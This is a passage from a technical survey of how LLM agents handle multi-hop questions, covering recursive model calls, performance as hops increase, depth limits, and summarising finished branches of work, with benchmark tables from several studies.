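A tree can also grow uncontrollably wide. In Zhang and colleagues' system, a short loop of code can launch thousands of calls. When they gave Qwen3-Coder the instructions they had written for GPT-5, it made thousands of calls for basic tasks. A depth limit does not prevent this, because all the calls can be at the same depth.

In one example, the model had to say whether a list of 3,182 trivia questions included more that asked for a description or abstract concept than for a number. Qwen3-Coder wrote a function that classified each line in a separate call. Zhang and colleagues report that it made hundreds to thousands of calls for this task, while GPT-5 made about ten. Qwen3-Coder still got the right answer, and the run cost only $0.38.

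Zhang and colleagues added a warning to Qwen3-Coder's instructions that told it to put more text into each call. Even with this warning, the model averaged about 500 calls on the OOLONG questions it answered correctly in the main experiments. Having the program limit the number of calls would be more reliable.

Average costs can hide such runs. With GPT-5 and a maximum depth of two, an OOLONG question cost $1.10 on average, with a standard deviation of $3.25, so a few runs must have cost far more than the rest. Across their tests, Zhang and colleagues found that the median run with recursive calls at depth one cost less than the median run with GPT-5 alone, but the average was higher because the model struggled to find an answer in some runs. They suggest stopping the longest runs with a time limit.

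An agent can also lose an answer it has already found. In another run, Qwen3-Coder had to list all pairs of users who had asked certain kinds of question. In its first step, it classified the questions, built the list of pairs and stored it in a variable. It then tried to return the variable, but the program did not accept the attempt. The model checked its work and started again, repeating this several times with more calls. When the program finally prompted it for an answer, it wrote a new, incorrect one instead of returning the stored list. The run cost $1.12.

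In the Qwen3-Coder runs that Zhang and colleagues collected as training examples for a smaller model, 16% of turns misused the marker for a written final answer and 13% misused the one for returning a variable. Models also sometimes submitted a plan as the final answer. Another model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, ran out of output tokens in several runs because it had used too many on reasoning.

A dedicated place for the answer makes some of these mistakes less likely. In a later experiment, Zhang and colleagues told the model to write its answer to a file and ignored everything else it wrote. ReDel lets developers require a child agent to record its result by calling a special function. Either method helps the program distinguish an answer from a plan, but the agent still has to submit the right result.

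### Searching without hints

*Demystifying Deep Search* tests whether agents can find evidence, use it, and decline to answer when they don't have it. Its questions, such as "Who is the father of Kane Cornes?", give no hint of the steps needed to answer them, whereas most multi-hop questions, including the one about *III*, reveal those steps. An agent can answer the Cornes question by learning that Kane has a brother, Chad, that Chad's stepmother is Nicole, and that Nicole's husband is Graham Cornes.

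The researchers built the test from Wikipedia questions. They removed the direct link between the starting page and the answer, then looked for the shortest other route. They kept a question only if the model Qwen3-235B could answer it with all the evidence, but not with no evidence or with any one piece missing. Two researchers then reviewed about 450 of the remaining questions and accepted 200. Of these, 55% have two hops, 31% have three and 14% have more. Each agent searches a version of Wikipedia that hides each person or thing on the route until the agent has visited the page before it. The agent can make at most 40 tool calls and has a 32,000-token context.

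A model counts as having the evidence if it visited the necessary pages, could supply the missing facts when asked directly, or took another valid route. The F1 score for declining combines how often the model's refusals were justified with how often it declined when it lacked the evidence.

The table shows six of the 25 models. The last three columns are numbers of questions, calculated from the published percentages.

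| Model | Had evidence (%) | Correct (%) | Declining (F1, %) | Lacked evidence | Lacked it and declined | Lacked it but answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.0 | 50.5 | 8.9 | 42 | 2 | 13 |
| o3-Pro | 71.0 | 56.0 | 9.4 | 58 | 3 | 29 |
| Grok-4 | 74.0 | 50.5 | 37.6 | 52 | 19 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.0 | 44.5 | 28.6 | 52 | 13 | 14 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking mode | 72.5 | 21.5 | 6.6 | 55 | 2 | 2 |
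| Doubao-1.6-Flash | 54.5 | 13.5 | 54.0 | 91 | 58 | 9 |

GPT-5 found the evidence most often but almost never declined to answer. It answered 40 of the 42 questions for which it lacked evidence, and got 27 of them wrong.

Doubao-1.6-Flash had the highest score for declining, but it declined 64% of the questions for which it lacked evidence and 61% of those for which it had enough. The small difference suggests that the model was not aware of its weaknesses, although *Demystifying Deep Search* describes it that way. Its score would have been even higher, at 62.5%, if it had declined every question. Grok-4 distinguished better between the two cases, declining 37% of questions without evidence and 20% of those with it.

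A different problem with the measure is that o3-Pro probably knew many of the answers already, since it was right on 29 of the 55 questions it answered without the evidence. The researchers had removed questions that Qwen3-235B could answer from memory, but other models may know more. Declining all 55 would have avoided 26 wrong answers but lost 29 right ones. This might be worthwhile at an intermediate node, where a mistake can spread, but less so when a user can check the answer.

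All 200 questions can be answered from the pages provided, so a refusal in this test always means the search failed. Declining is still better than guessing at that point, but the score also rewards an agent that gives up too soon. Kim and colleagues' test with altered, unanswerable questions better measures whether an agent recognises that an answer is unavailable.

*Demystifying Deep Search* also describes how searches went wrong, but doesn't report how often. Some models stopped after a few failed searches and did not resume even when told to continue. In one case, a model had found that Chad was Kane's brother but did not open Chad's page, which held the next piece of evidence. Its claim that there was nothing more to find could be mistaken for a justified refusal.

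Other models lost track of what they had found and searched for the same people again. For example, a model would visit Kane's page and then Chad's, reason about the family, and search for Kane again. Each repeated search used one of the 40 calls and filled more of the limited context with duplicate text. As the context grew, some models also failed to mark their final answers as instructed, at first occasionally and then every time.

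## Whether performance breaks down after two hops

In most tests of question trees, scores fall steadily as questions gain hops, with no sharper drop after the second hop, despite a common belief that the trees cope with two hops and break down at three. Questions with more hops also tend to need evidence that is harder to find, which accounts for a good part of the decline.

The belief can also be about the number of hops, each depending on an earlier answer, the number of branches, which an agent can work on separately, or the number of levels of recursion in the tree. These can vary independently. The question about *III* has three hops, which fit in a tree of depth one or two. An agent can even answer a multi-hop question without a tree. Hi-Q, Kim and colleagues' system, split only 45.2% of its MuSiQue questions, although all have at least two hops.

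Scores would decline with each added hop even without a breakdown. If an agent gets each hop right 80% of the time and its errors are independent, the *p*^*n* model predicts success on 64% of two-hop questions, 51% of three-hop questions and 41% of four-hop questions. Performance breaks down after two hops only if it falls more steeply than this.

### Longer chains on MuSiQue

The table gives F1 on MuSiQue for Hi-Q, IRCoT and PropRAG. IRCoT alternates between reasoning and searching in one long prompt, and PropRAG searches a network of statements that a model extracts from the documents in advance. The "steady decline" column shows what the *p*^*n* model predicts from Hi-Q's two-hop score.

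| Hops | Hi-Q | Steady decline | IRCoT | PropRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64.3 | 64.3 | – | – |
| 3 | 55.2 | 51.6 | 43.4 | 43.1 |
| 4 | 39.2 | 41.3 | 26.9 | 35.4 |

Hi-Q did better than the prediction at three hops and slightly worse at four. Its F1 score fell 9.1 points between two and three hops and 16.0 between three and four, so any breakdown would come after the third hop. The comparison is rough because F1 gives partial credit, unlike a success rate. The four-hop score is also the least certain, since only about 170 of the 1,000 sampled questions are likely to have four hops.

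Hi-Q scores higher than the other methods at both three and four hops, but the results do not show a gentler decline. Between three and four hops, IRCoT lost 16.5 points, almost the same as Hi-Q, and PropRAG lost only 7.7. Kim and colleagues nevertheless conclude that Hi-Q degrades more gracefully than the other methods.

Drift seems to explain little of this. When Kim and colleagues switched off the check that compares each split with its parent question, F1 fell by 0.6 points at two hops, 0.8 at three and 1.0 at four. This pattern would fit small changes of wording adding up over several splits, but the differences are too small to rely on.

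All these scores come from GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024. On the full MuSiQue collection, Hi-Q had an F1 of 59.3 with Qwen3.6-27B, a newer open model, and 50.6 with GPT-4o mini. Kim and colleagues warn against comparing the two scores directly because the set-ups differ, and they do not break down the newer score by hop count.

A remedy can also help at one hop count and hurt at another. *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2026) compares searching again at every hop with searching again only where a trained predictor flags missing evidence. On three-hop MuSiQue questions, repeating every search lowered accuracy by 2.1 points, while targeted searching raised it by 2.1. The paper attributes the drop to unnecessary passages that mislead later steps. But such passages should do at least as much harm at four hops, where both methods produced large gains, so the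 three-hop result may partly be noise.

### More branches, with equally hard searches

Longer questions require an agent to find more passages, and it needs all of them. Kim and colleagues looked at a filtered set of 279 MuSiQue questions that Hi-Q had to split. Searching with the original question returned every necessary passage for only 7.9% of them. Searching with the subquestions returned, in total, every necessary passage for 57.7%, which still left over 40% of the questions with incomplete evidence.

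To see what happens when searching does not get harder, Kim and colleagues used the 400 questions they had built from MuSiQue facts. Each fact came with one correct passage and three misleading ones, so 25% of the passages were useful no matter how many facts a question needed. The researchers also forced Hi-Q to split every question. The table gives exact match for 100 questions of each size, so one point is one question.

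| Facts needed | Hi-Q | Hi-Q with the correct subquestions supplied | IRCoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| 4 | 97 | 98 | 94 |
| 5 | 95 | 97 | 85 |

Hi-Q stayed at 95 or above throughout, even with GPT-4o mini. Supplying the correct subquestions barely helped, so the model had little trouble writing them itself. IRCoT's accuracy, however, began to decline at four facts.

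This is good evidence that extra branches need not cause a breakdown, but weaker evidence about hops, because adding facts to these questions gives the agent more branches to combine rather than a longer chain to follow. The later searches therefore do not each depend on finding a new bridge entity, and an error in one branch is less likely to send the others to the wrong articles.

Ordinary benchmarks also suggest that branches are easier than chains. Hi-Q got an exact match on 85.5% of the 235 comparison questions in its 2WikiMultiHopQA sample. Answering these questions typically requires finding the same kind of fact about two people or things. Hi-Q scored 64.5% on the whole sample, which implies about 58% on the other questions. Comparison questions are easier to guess, though, because the answer is often one of two names in the question.

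### One to four hops in a novel

*NovelHopQA* varies the number of hops and the length of the text separately. It has 1,000 questions at each hop count from one to four, based on 83 public-domain novels. GPT-4o wrote a question about one paragraph, then rewrote it each time the researchers added another paragraph, so that the final version drew on all of them. Each hop in this test is therefore one more paragraph that the question draws on, and that paragraph does not always supply a bridge entity. Human checkers agreed with the stated number of hops about 95% of the time.

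Seven models, including o1, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered the questions. The table gives their average accuracy (%).

| Text the model read | 1 hop | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the relevant paragraphs | 94.2 | 93.8 | 93.5 | 93.2 |
| 64,000 tokens | 86.4 | 79.5 | 77.1 | 73.8 |
| 96,000 tokens | 83.5 | 76.5 | 74.7 | 71.9 |
| 128,000 tokens | 81.7 | 73.5 | 72.0 | 68.9 |

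At every length, the largest drop, 7 to 8 points, came between one and two hops, so if these models had a threshold, it was at the second hop. The drop from two hops to three was only about 2 points, the smallest of any step.

When the models were given only the relevant paragraphs, accuracy fell by just one point from one hop to four. The researchers then removed every question that any of the seven models had missed before testing the longer excerpts, so almost all of the accuracy lost on those excerpts must come from the surrounding text. A model can combine four paragraphs when given only those four, but finding all four in a long excerpt is harder than finding one.

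### How models from 2026 do

The best support for the belief comes from tests of more recent models. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 41 questions about invented finance and insurance documents. A typical question might require an agent to find which version of a fund's rules applied on a given date, then a clause in that version, then a figure in a monthly report. The models used command-line tools to search either a folder with only the relevant files or one with the whole collection, and tried each question three times. The table shows the six models' average accuracy (%).

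| Hops | Questions | Relevant files only | Whole collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 100 | 97.2 |
| 3 | 9 | 92.5 | 79.6 |
| 4 | 17 | 84.5 | 70.5 |
| 5 | 7 | 66.3 | 57.1 |

With the whole collection, the models lost 17.6 points between two and three hops, more than at any later step. The *p*^*n* model, starting from 97.2%, predicts a loss of only about 1.4 points. From these figures alone, one could reasonably conclude that two hops is the limit of reliable performance.

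The test is very small, however. A loss of 17.6 points equals one or two of the nine three-hop questions, and repeating a question three times does not make it more representative. The two-hop questions may also have been easy. With only the relevant files, the largest loss came between four and five hops, so even within this test, where performance drops most depends on how hard the search is. The hop counts are Sánchez's own labels, based on how the documents were meant to fit together. An audit also found two of the 41 questions defective.

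Performance can drop even at two hops. Sánchez also tested six models on chart-reading questions, with Grok 4.6 in place of GLM-5.3. Five scored 100% on one-hop questions but between 91.2% and 95.6% on two-hop ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher on two-hop questions (92.6%) than on one-hop ones (67.6%), which suggests that it had trouble reading some of the images.

Much longer chains remain difficult. Chenene, Rosas-Hinostroza and colleagues (2026) built the questions in *Wikidata Search Traces* from Wikidata, a public database of facts about more than 100 million people, places and things. They started with a known answer, such as a motor race, and described it by naming related things, such as its circuit. They then replaced a name, such as the circuit's, with a description, so that an agent had to identify the circuit first. They repeated this step at least once. At each stage, a program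 checked that the question still had exactly one answer and that every new clue was necessary.

When the models called search functions directly, gpt-6-luna answered 40 of 50 questions about a single entity but only 9 of 50 multi-hop questions. Qwen3.8-27B answered 40 single-entity questions and 20 multi-hop questions. Chenene and colleagues then let the models call the same functions from Python code, keep the results in variables, and send selected evidence to separate model calls. The multi-hop score rose to 19 for gpt-6-luna and 28 for Qwen3.8-27B, and their single-entity scores rose to 42 and 46, respectively.

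The models did not change, so some of the multi-hop failures must have come from how they handled evidence. But the two set-ups allowed different numbers of searches, and the experiment does not show how much the separate calls contributed. It also does not show where the decline starts, because it compares single-entity questions with a group of questions of several depths.

The leading models do well on web searches that take many steps. On BrowseComp, the open-web test that BrowseComp-Plus is based on, R&D World (2026) lists 88.0% for Claude Mythos 5 working alone and 93.3% for a version with several agents. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* lists 90.8% for Claude Opus 5 on agentic search, higher than Claude Fable 5's score. These scores suggest that performance does not generally break down at three hops, but they are averages over questions without hop counts, so they could hide a decline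 on the questions with the most hops.

### What deeper recursion does

In the May 2026 version of their paper on recursive language models, Zhang and colleagues tested depth limits of zero to three. Even with a limit of zero, the model can run code on the text.

CodeQA consists of multiple-choice questions about software projects. OOLONG-Pairs uses a shorter list than OOLONG, about 32,000 tokens, but the model must find all pairs of entries that meet certain conditions, so the work grows with the square of the list's length. Scores are F1 for OOLONG-Pairs and percentages for the other tests.

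| Model | Test | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | CodeQA | 58.0 | 62.0 | 66.0 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5 | BrowseComp-Plus | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| GPT-5 | OOLONG | 36.0 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5 | OOLONG-Pairs | 43.9 | 58.0 | 65.5 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder | CodeQA | 66.0 | 56.0 | 54.0 | 44.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder | BrowseComp-Plus | 46.0 | 44.7 | 68.0 | 68.7 |
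| Qwen3-Coder | OOLONG | 43.5 | 48.0 | 26.0 | 32.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder | OOLONG-Pairs | 17.3 | 23.1 | 19.0 | 21.1 |

GPT-5, which passed its sub-calls to the smaller GPT-5 mini, gained most from deeper recursion on OOLONG-Pairs, where its score rose from 58.0 at depth one to 76.0 at depth three. The average cost per question rose only from $0.33 to $0.39. OOLONG-Pairs has just 20 questions, so the size of the gain is uncertain. On the other tests, going beyond depth one made little difference to GPT-5, except on CodeQA, where its score rose and then fell.

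At depth two, Qwen3-Coder's OOLONG score fell from 48.0 to 26.0, while its BrowseComp-Plus score rose from 44.7 to 68.0. Zhang and colleagues say that deeper recursion worsened the model's performance on average, and they blame errors in its code. Its runs contained syntax errors far more often than GPT-5's, and with deeper recursion the models it called could make the same errors.

This explanation fits OOLONG but not BrowseComp-Plus, where the same model wrote the same kind of code and gained more than 20 points. Qwen3-Coder's average across the four tests also fell only slightly, from 43.0 at depth one to 41.8 at depth two and 41.5 at depth three. Its results are better described as a large gain on one test and losses on the others.

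How a model splits a task can matter more than how deeply it is allowed to recurse. Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-5.2 on LongCoT-mini, a set of problems whose subproblems depend on one another. The model solved 38.7% on its own and 50.6% as a recursive model with a depth limit of one. Hints about how to break the problems down raised this to 65.6% at the same depth. On the mathematics problems, recursion without hints cut the score from 26.0% to 5.6%, and adding hints raised it to 32.0%. Some of the overall gain probably comes from the ability to run code, since the highest scores were in logic and chess.

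For ordinary multi-hop questions, one level of splitting seems to provide much of the benefit. Kim and colleagues ran a reduced version of Hi-Q with a depth limit of one instead of four. Averaged over the three benchmarks, exact match fell by 3.3 points and F1 by 4.2 points. They also shortened the model's written reasoning, so the depth limit may account for only part of this loss. Other tasks need more levels. On the ReCAP cooking recipe, a limit of two or three caused most runs to fail.

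There is also a theoretical reason not to expect too much from one or two extra levels. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* proves that recursion to a fixed depth cannot solve any class of problems that a model could not solve in a single context it manages well, for example by summarising as it goes. The advantage appears only when the depth can grow with the problem, which is why some researchers train models to recurse through many levels. The proof concerns what is possible in principle, and a fixed depth can still make a real model more accurate.

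### Wang's reproduction

In *Think, But Don't Overthink* (March 2026), Wang reached a more negative conclusion. Wang ran Zhang and colleagues' system with two open models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, and compared depth limits of one and two with the plain models. The two tests were OOLONG and S-NIAH, a needle-in-a-haystack test with a single hidden number.

| Test | Model | Plain model | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
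|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-NIAH | DeepSeek v3.2 | 100.0 | 85.0 | 70.0 |
| S-NIAH | Kimi K2 | 100.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| OOLONG | DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.0 | 42.1 | 33.7 |
| OOLONG | Kimi K2 | 86.6 | 60.0 | 55.0 |

Raising the depth limit from one to two lowered three of the four scores, left the other unchanged and made the system much slower. DeepSeek took an average of 3.6 seconds per S-NIAH question on its own, 89.3 seconds at depth one and 344.5 seconds at depth two. Kimi took up to 545.5 seconds at depth two. DeepSeek's token use fell from 25,200 at depth one to 20,100 at depth two. Wang thinks some runs crashed early and others got stuck in loops. Zhang and colleagues' system also makes its calls one at a time, and they expect parallel calls to make it much faster.

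In one of Wang's traces, from an S-NIAH run at depth two, DeepSeek had to find the "special magic numbers for unknown" in the text. It instead replied with 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126, the magic numbers of nuclear physics, which are the particle counts that make an atomic nucleus especially stable. Wang concludes that deep recursion made the model lose touch with the text. The wording of the question may have contributed, because "unknown" seems to stand where the test would normally name a keyword. A child that received this question without the text would probably treat it as a physics question.

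In another run, DeepSeek spent 741.5 seconds on an OOLONG question at depth two. It labelled every entry, counted the labels and compared the totals in a long written explanation, but did not give the answer in the required form. Kimi made a similar mistake at depth one, after more than 20 minutes. It had worked out that the answer was 5, but returned a line of Python code that would print it.

The 0% for plain DeepSeek on OOLONG was a formatting failure too. Wang checked the responses and found that the model had worked out the answers but surrounded them with long explanations, which the scoring program did not accept. The rise from 0% to 42.1% at depth one is therefore no evidence that recursion improved the model's reasoning, although Wang presents it as a major success for the method. Kimi, which followed the format, scored much higher without recursion than with it.

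Wang ran each condition once, on 20 questions. DeepSeek's fall from 85% to 70% on S-NIAH is a difference of three questions, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 45% of the time. Kimi's fall from 60% to 55% on OOLONG is a difference of one question. Wang argues that the effects are too large to be accidental and cites DeepSeek's fall from 100% to 70%. That difference is unlikely to be chance, but it compares depth two with no recursion, so it does not show that depth two is worse than depth one.

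### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies' results agree more than their conclusions do. OOLONG is the only test on which both report scores for depths one and two. On it, adding a second level lowered the scores of three of the four models (Qwen3-Coder by 22.0 points, DeepSeek by 8.4 and Kimi by 5.0) and raised GPT-5's by only 0.5.

The large gains from deeper recursion were on OOLONG-Pairs and BrowseComp-Plus, which Wang did not use. Wang's results are therefore a reason to avoid extra levels on simple tasks, but they provide little evidence about harder ones. Finding one hidden number requires no splitting. OOLONG requires one level, since the agent can have each part of the list labelled in a separate call and then count the labels with code. On such tasks, a child that can make its own calls has nothing useful to delegate and more ways to go wrong. In BrowseComp-Plus, a child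 might need to do a substantial search of its own, which could explain why Qwen3-Coder gained there, but neither study tested this.

Text length may also have contributed. Wang's OOLONG texts ranged from about 1,000 to 65,000 tokens, while Zhang and colleagues used texts of about 131,000. A model that can already read the whole text well, as Kimi apparently could, has less to gain from dividing it up.

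The models also differ in how reliably they meet the system's requirements, which are to write working code, wait for its output and mark the final answer in a particular way. Kimi's recursive runs all failed at first because the program could not read the tags around the model's reasoning, so Wang changed the program to remove the tags. At each additional level, every child that makes its own calls must meet the same requirements, so a small rate of formatting errors can cancel out the benefit of a better split. Those errors would lower the score just as much on a one-hop question as on a four-hop question.

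## Summarising finished branches

An agent can save room in a shared transcript by replacing finished work with a short summary. In the running example, everything the agent read to identify Stanton Moore and his birthplace could shrink to "Stanton Moore was born in New Orleans". This delays overflow and leaves less text to cause context rot, but the agent has to choose what to keep before it knows what later nodes will need.

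Methods differ mainly in when they summarise. Some summarise the older text when the context window is nearly full, whatever the agent is doing. Others summarise each branch once the agent has settled its subquestion.

### Summarising by age

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ReSum*, describe a simple version for agents that search the web:

1. The agent searches and reads as usual, and the program adds every step to the transcript.
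2. When the transcript approaches the context limit, the program sends it to a summarising model, which picks out the evidence found so far.
3. The program replaces the transcript with the original question and the summary.
4. The agent carries on from there until the transcript fills up again.

*CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) also keeps the last two exchanges word for word, so the agent can see exactly where it was. The program compacts when fewer than 10,240 tokens remain. As described, the new context includes the user's request only as part of the summary, which creates another opportunity for drift. ReSum avoids this by copying the question unchanged. According to *Slipstream* (2026), working systems usually compact well before the window is full, to avoid context rot.

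Wu and colleagues tested ReSum on three agents with 32,000-token windows. On average across three sets of questions, it scored 4.5 percentage points higher than ReAct, which keeps everything and has to stop when the window is full. They report a further gain of 8.2 points from training the agents to work with summaries, but the gain works out to 4.4 points from the scores in their tables.

Much of ReSum's benefit seems to come from letting the agent continue working. With a different agent, its advantage over ReAct on BrowseComp was 6.8 points with a 32,000-token limit and 2.3 points with a 128,000-token limit.

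The choice of summarising model can matter as much as the decision to summarise. The largest of the three agents scored 12.8% on BrowseComp with ReAct, 12.2% with summaries by Qwen3-30B and 18.8% with summaries by GPT-OSS-120B. Li and colleagues saw a similar effect on 200 software tasks, where the same agent solved 49.0% with the worst of three summarisers and 55.5% with the best.

### Summarising by branch

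A method that goes by age can interrupt the agent halfway through a subquestion, when it still needs the details. Waiting until the branch is finished avoids this, and still keeps the transcript short. An agent that completes one branch before starting the next has only one path of unfinished nodes at any time, from the root to the current node. If each node adds *t* tokens, each summary takes *s* tokens and each split produces *b* subquestions, a tree of depth *d* needs a context of at most

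(*d* + 1)*t* + *d*(*b* − 1)*s*.

If each node takes 4,000 tokens and each summary 100, summarising finished branches cuts the context needed for a binary tree of depth 4 from 124,000 tokens to 20,400. For a ternary tree of depth 5, it cuts the context from 1,456,000 tokens to 25,000. Giving each node a separate context would reduce these figures further, to 4,200 tokens for the binary tree and 4,300 for the ternary tree. But in a shared context, the model can also read the original question and the unfinished work of the current node's ancestors, which should make drift less likely.

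In *HiAgent*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write a subgoal before acting. Once the model decided that it had met the subgoal, it replaced the steps in its context with a summary that noted whether they had succeeded. Across five sets of planning tasks and text games, the success rate rose from 21% to 42% and the average context shrank by 35%.

Some of that gain came from the subgoals themselves. When Hu and colleagues kept the subgoals but left the finished steps in the context, success was 30 points higher than without subgoals and 20 points lower than with HiAgent. Those differences match the results for only one of the five sets, about changing a tyre, where success rose from 10% to 60%. On that set, summarising accounts for about two-fifths of the improvement.

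In *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) give the agent two commands, "branch" and "return". In the running example, the agent would open a branch to find the performer's birthplace, search for as long as necessary, and return "New Orleans". The program would then delete everything between the two commands and add the returned message to the main thread.

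The table gives the percentage of 150 BrowseComp-Plus questions that one model, Seed-OSS-36B, answered correctly. In reinforcement learning, the model practises on similar questions and is rewarded for correct answers. For the last column, the training also penalised the model for handling branches badly, such as by doing long searches in the main thread.

| Method | Context window | No extra training | Reinforcement learning | With penalties |
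|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 32K | 28.6 | 44.6 | – |
| Keep everything | 327K | 47.8 | 54.0 | – |
| Summarise when full | 32K | 38.6 | 52.7 | – |
| Context Folding | 32K | 42.0 | 56.7 | 62.0 |

Context Folding's best score is 9.3 points higher than the best score of the agent that summarised when its window was full. But when both had the same kind of training, the difference was 4 points, or six questions, which could easily be chance. The results are good evidence that either kind of summary helps when the window is small, but weak evidence that summarising by branch is better. Before training, the agent did best with a large window and no summaries.

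Context Folding also does not allow a branch inside another branch. In a binary tree of depth 4, each of the root's two children heads a subtree of 15 nodes. At 4,000 tokens per node, the agent would accumulate 60,000 tokens in a single branch before it could fold any of them.

*AgentFold* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is more flexible. After each step, the agent either writes a short summary of that step or merges it with a run of earlier summaries into one conclusion. In one case, it reduced 11 unsuccessful steps to a note that the approach was a dead end. After 100 steps, its context averaged about 7,000 tokens, 92% less than ReAct's. AgentFold scored 36.2% on BrowseComp, compared with 30.0% for DeepSeek-V3.1, a model more than 20 times its size. The two models were also trained differently, so the comparison does not show how much the summarising contributed.

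### Spine

Spine, which Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Spine*, published in October 2026, applies the same idea to a tree of any depth. The agent marks the start and end of each subtask with the commands Open and Close. On the running example, it might issue these:

```
Open   "Find the birthplace of the performer of III"
    Open   "Find the performer of III"
    Close  "Stanton Moore"
    Open   "Find Stanton Moore's birthplace"
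    Close  "New Orleans"
Close  "Stanton Moore was born in New Orleans"
Open   "Find when the Battle of New Orleans started"
```

The program stores all the work in a tree and rebuilds the model's context from it before each call. It includes unfinished subtasks in full and finished ones only as results. After the first Close, the context no longer includes the search for the performer, but it still includes the model's other work on the birthplace question. After the third, it includes only "Stanton Moore was born in New Orleans" from that branch. Another command closes one subtask and opens the next in a single step, and another hands independent subtasks to other agents.

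Xiang and colleagues built Spine into Codex and tested it on SWE-Milestone, which has 98 milestones in seven software projects. The score in this table comes from runs with GPT-5.6 Sol and measures both whether new features work and whether old ones still work.

| Method | Score (%) | Milestones completed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex's own compaction | 38.1 | 14 | $681 |
| Context Folding, without training | 37.1 | 13 | $596 |
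| A subagent for every subtask | 42.4 | 17 | $1,750 |
| Spine | 42.6 | 19 | $461 |

Spine did about as well as subagents at roughly a quarter of the cost. It beat ordinary Codex by five milestones, which is a small lead for a test with only seven projects, but it also raised the scores of three other models on that test.

The clearest evidence that nesting helps comes from three of the projects, which Xiang and colleagues ran three times in each setting. Limiting Spine to one level of subtasks lowered the scores by 5.6 to 7.8 points and made the contexts longer. When the program kept the tree but stopped showing the model which subtasks were open, scores fell by similar amounts and the average input grew by 64% to 97%. Xiang and colleagues think the model lost track of its open subtasks and closed them late. Summarising by branch therefore depends on the agent noticing when a branch is finished.

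### What a summary can lose

Suppose that while looking up Moore's birthplace, the agent reads a long article about New Orleans, which mentions that the fighting around the city began on December 14, 1814, and that the main battle was on January 8, 1815. The birthplace question and its two children take up 12,000 tokens, which the agent replaces with "Stanton Moore was born in New Orleans". This summary answers the subquestion correctly and saves nearly all of the space, but it omits the start date. The agent then searches for the battle, finds a page that gives only January 8, and returns the wrong date.

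*KVMem* (2026) argues that no method of summarising can guarantee that a summary keeps the details later questions will need. Two different histories can produce the same summary, for example if one article puts the start of the fighting on December 14 and another puts it on December 23. An agent that has only the summary cannot tell which history it came from, so it cannot reliably answer a later question about the date. The only sure protection is to know the later questions when writing the summary.

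A question tree provides some of that knowledge. If the agent has already planned to ask when the battle started, it can see that the date is worth keeping. In Context Folding and Spine, the parent's text is still in the context when the agent writes its result, so the agent may notice what to keep. But it may still drop details needed for questions it has not thought of yet.

In *CompAct-Bench*, Jiayi Chen, Lizhe Chen and colleagues measured how much summaries lose, using 200 tasks that an agent had solved three times out of three. Each test stopped a successful run partway through and had one of 12 models summarise the history to about 10% of its length. The agent then continued from the summary, with only as many steps as the successful run had left. It completed 56.7% of the tasks on average, and 68.5% with the best summariser, Claude Opus 5.

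The table shows how success (%) depended on when the summary replaced the history.

| Task | A quarter of the way through | Halfway | Three-quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching the web | 52.9 | 42.6 | 34.6 |
| Fixing software | 64.0 | 72.7 | 86.1 |

A coding agent can recover some of what the summary left out from the files it has changed, but a search agent's findings exist only in its context. Most question trees are more like search tasks, so Spine's results on software may overstate how well it would work on them.

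The *CompAct-Bench* test is also harsher than ordinary use. The search histories averaged only 35,300 tokens and would have fitted in the context window without a summary. An agent interrupted late in a run had few steps left to find lost evidence again.

Summaries can omit important information or present a guess as fact. Among the failed runs, agents were 18.2 percentage points more likely to repeat finished work if the summary had left out something important. Summaries presented a guess as fact in 56.7% of the failures in which the agent stopped early, and in 46.0% of those in which it ran out of steps. In a question tree, "the performer may be Stanton Moore" could become "the performer is Stanton Moore", and later nodes would have no record of the doubt.

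An agent can also lose track of its progress when its history is summarised. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) compared agents' next actions after a summary with their next actions after the full history. Agents given the summary more often kept working when the task was already finished.

Repeated summarising adds to the risk. Ye and colleagues calculate that a detail with a 1% chance of being lost in each rewriting has a 36.6% chance of surviving 100 of them. The 1% is an assumption, and the calculation applies to agents that rewrite their whole history at every step. With nested summaries, a fact found at a leaf passes through at most one summary per level. In a tree of depth 4, it would have a 96% chance of surviving at the same 1% loss rate.

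### Compaction compared with recursive language models

Zhang and colleagues compared compaction with their recursive language models, which keep the text outside the context and use code to call a model on parts of it. Their compaction agent reads until its context is full, summarises what it has read, and then continues. The table shows this agent's scores beside those of the recursive models at depth one. As before, OOLONG-Pairs scores are F1 and the others are percentages.

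| Test | Text length (tokens) | GPT-5 alone | GPT-5, compaction | GPT-5, recursive | Qwen3-Coder, compaction | Qwen3-Coder, recursive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQA | 23K–4.2M | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 50.0 | 56.0 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 6M–11M | 0.0 | 70.5 | 91.3 | 38.0 | 44.7 |
| OOLONG | 131K | 44.0 | 46.0 | 56.0 | 44.1 | 48.0 |
| OOLONG-Pairs | 32K | 0.1 | 0.1 | 58.0 | 0.3 | 23.1 |

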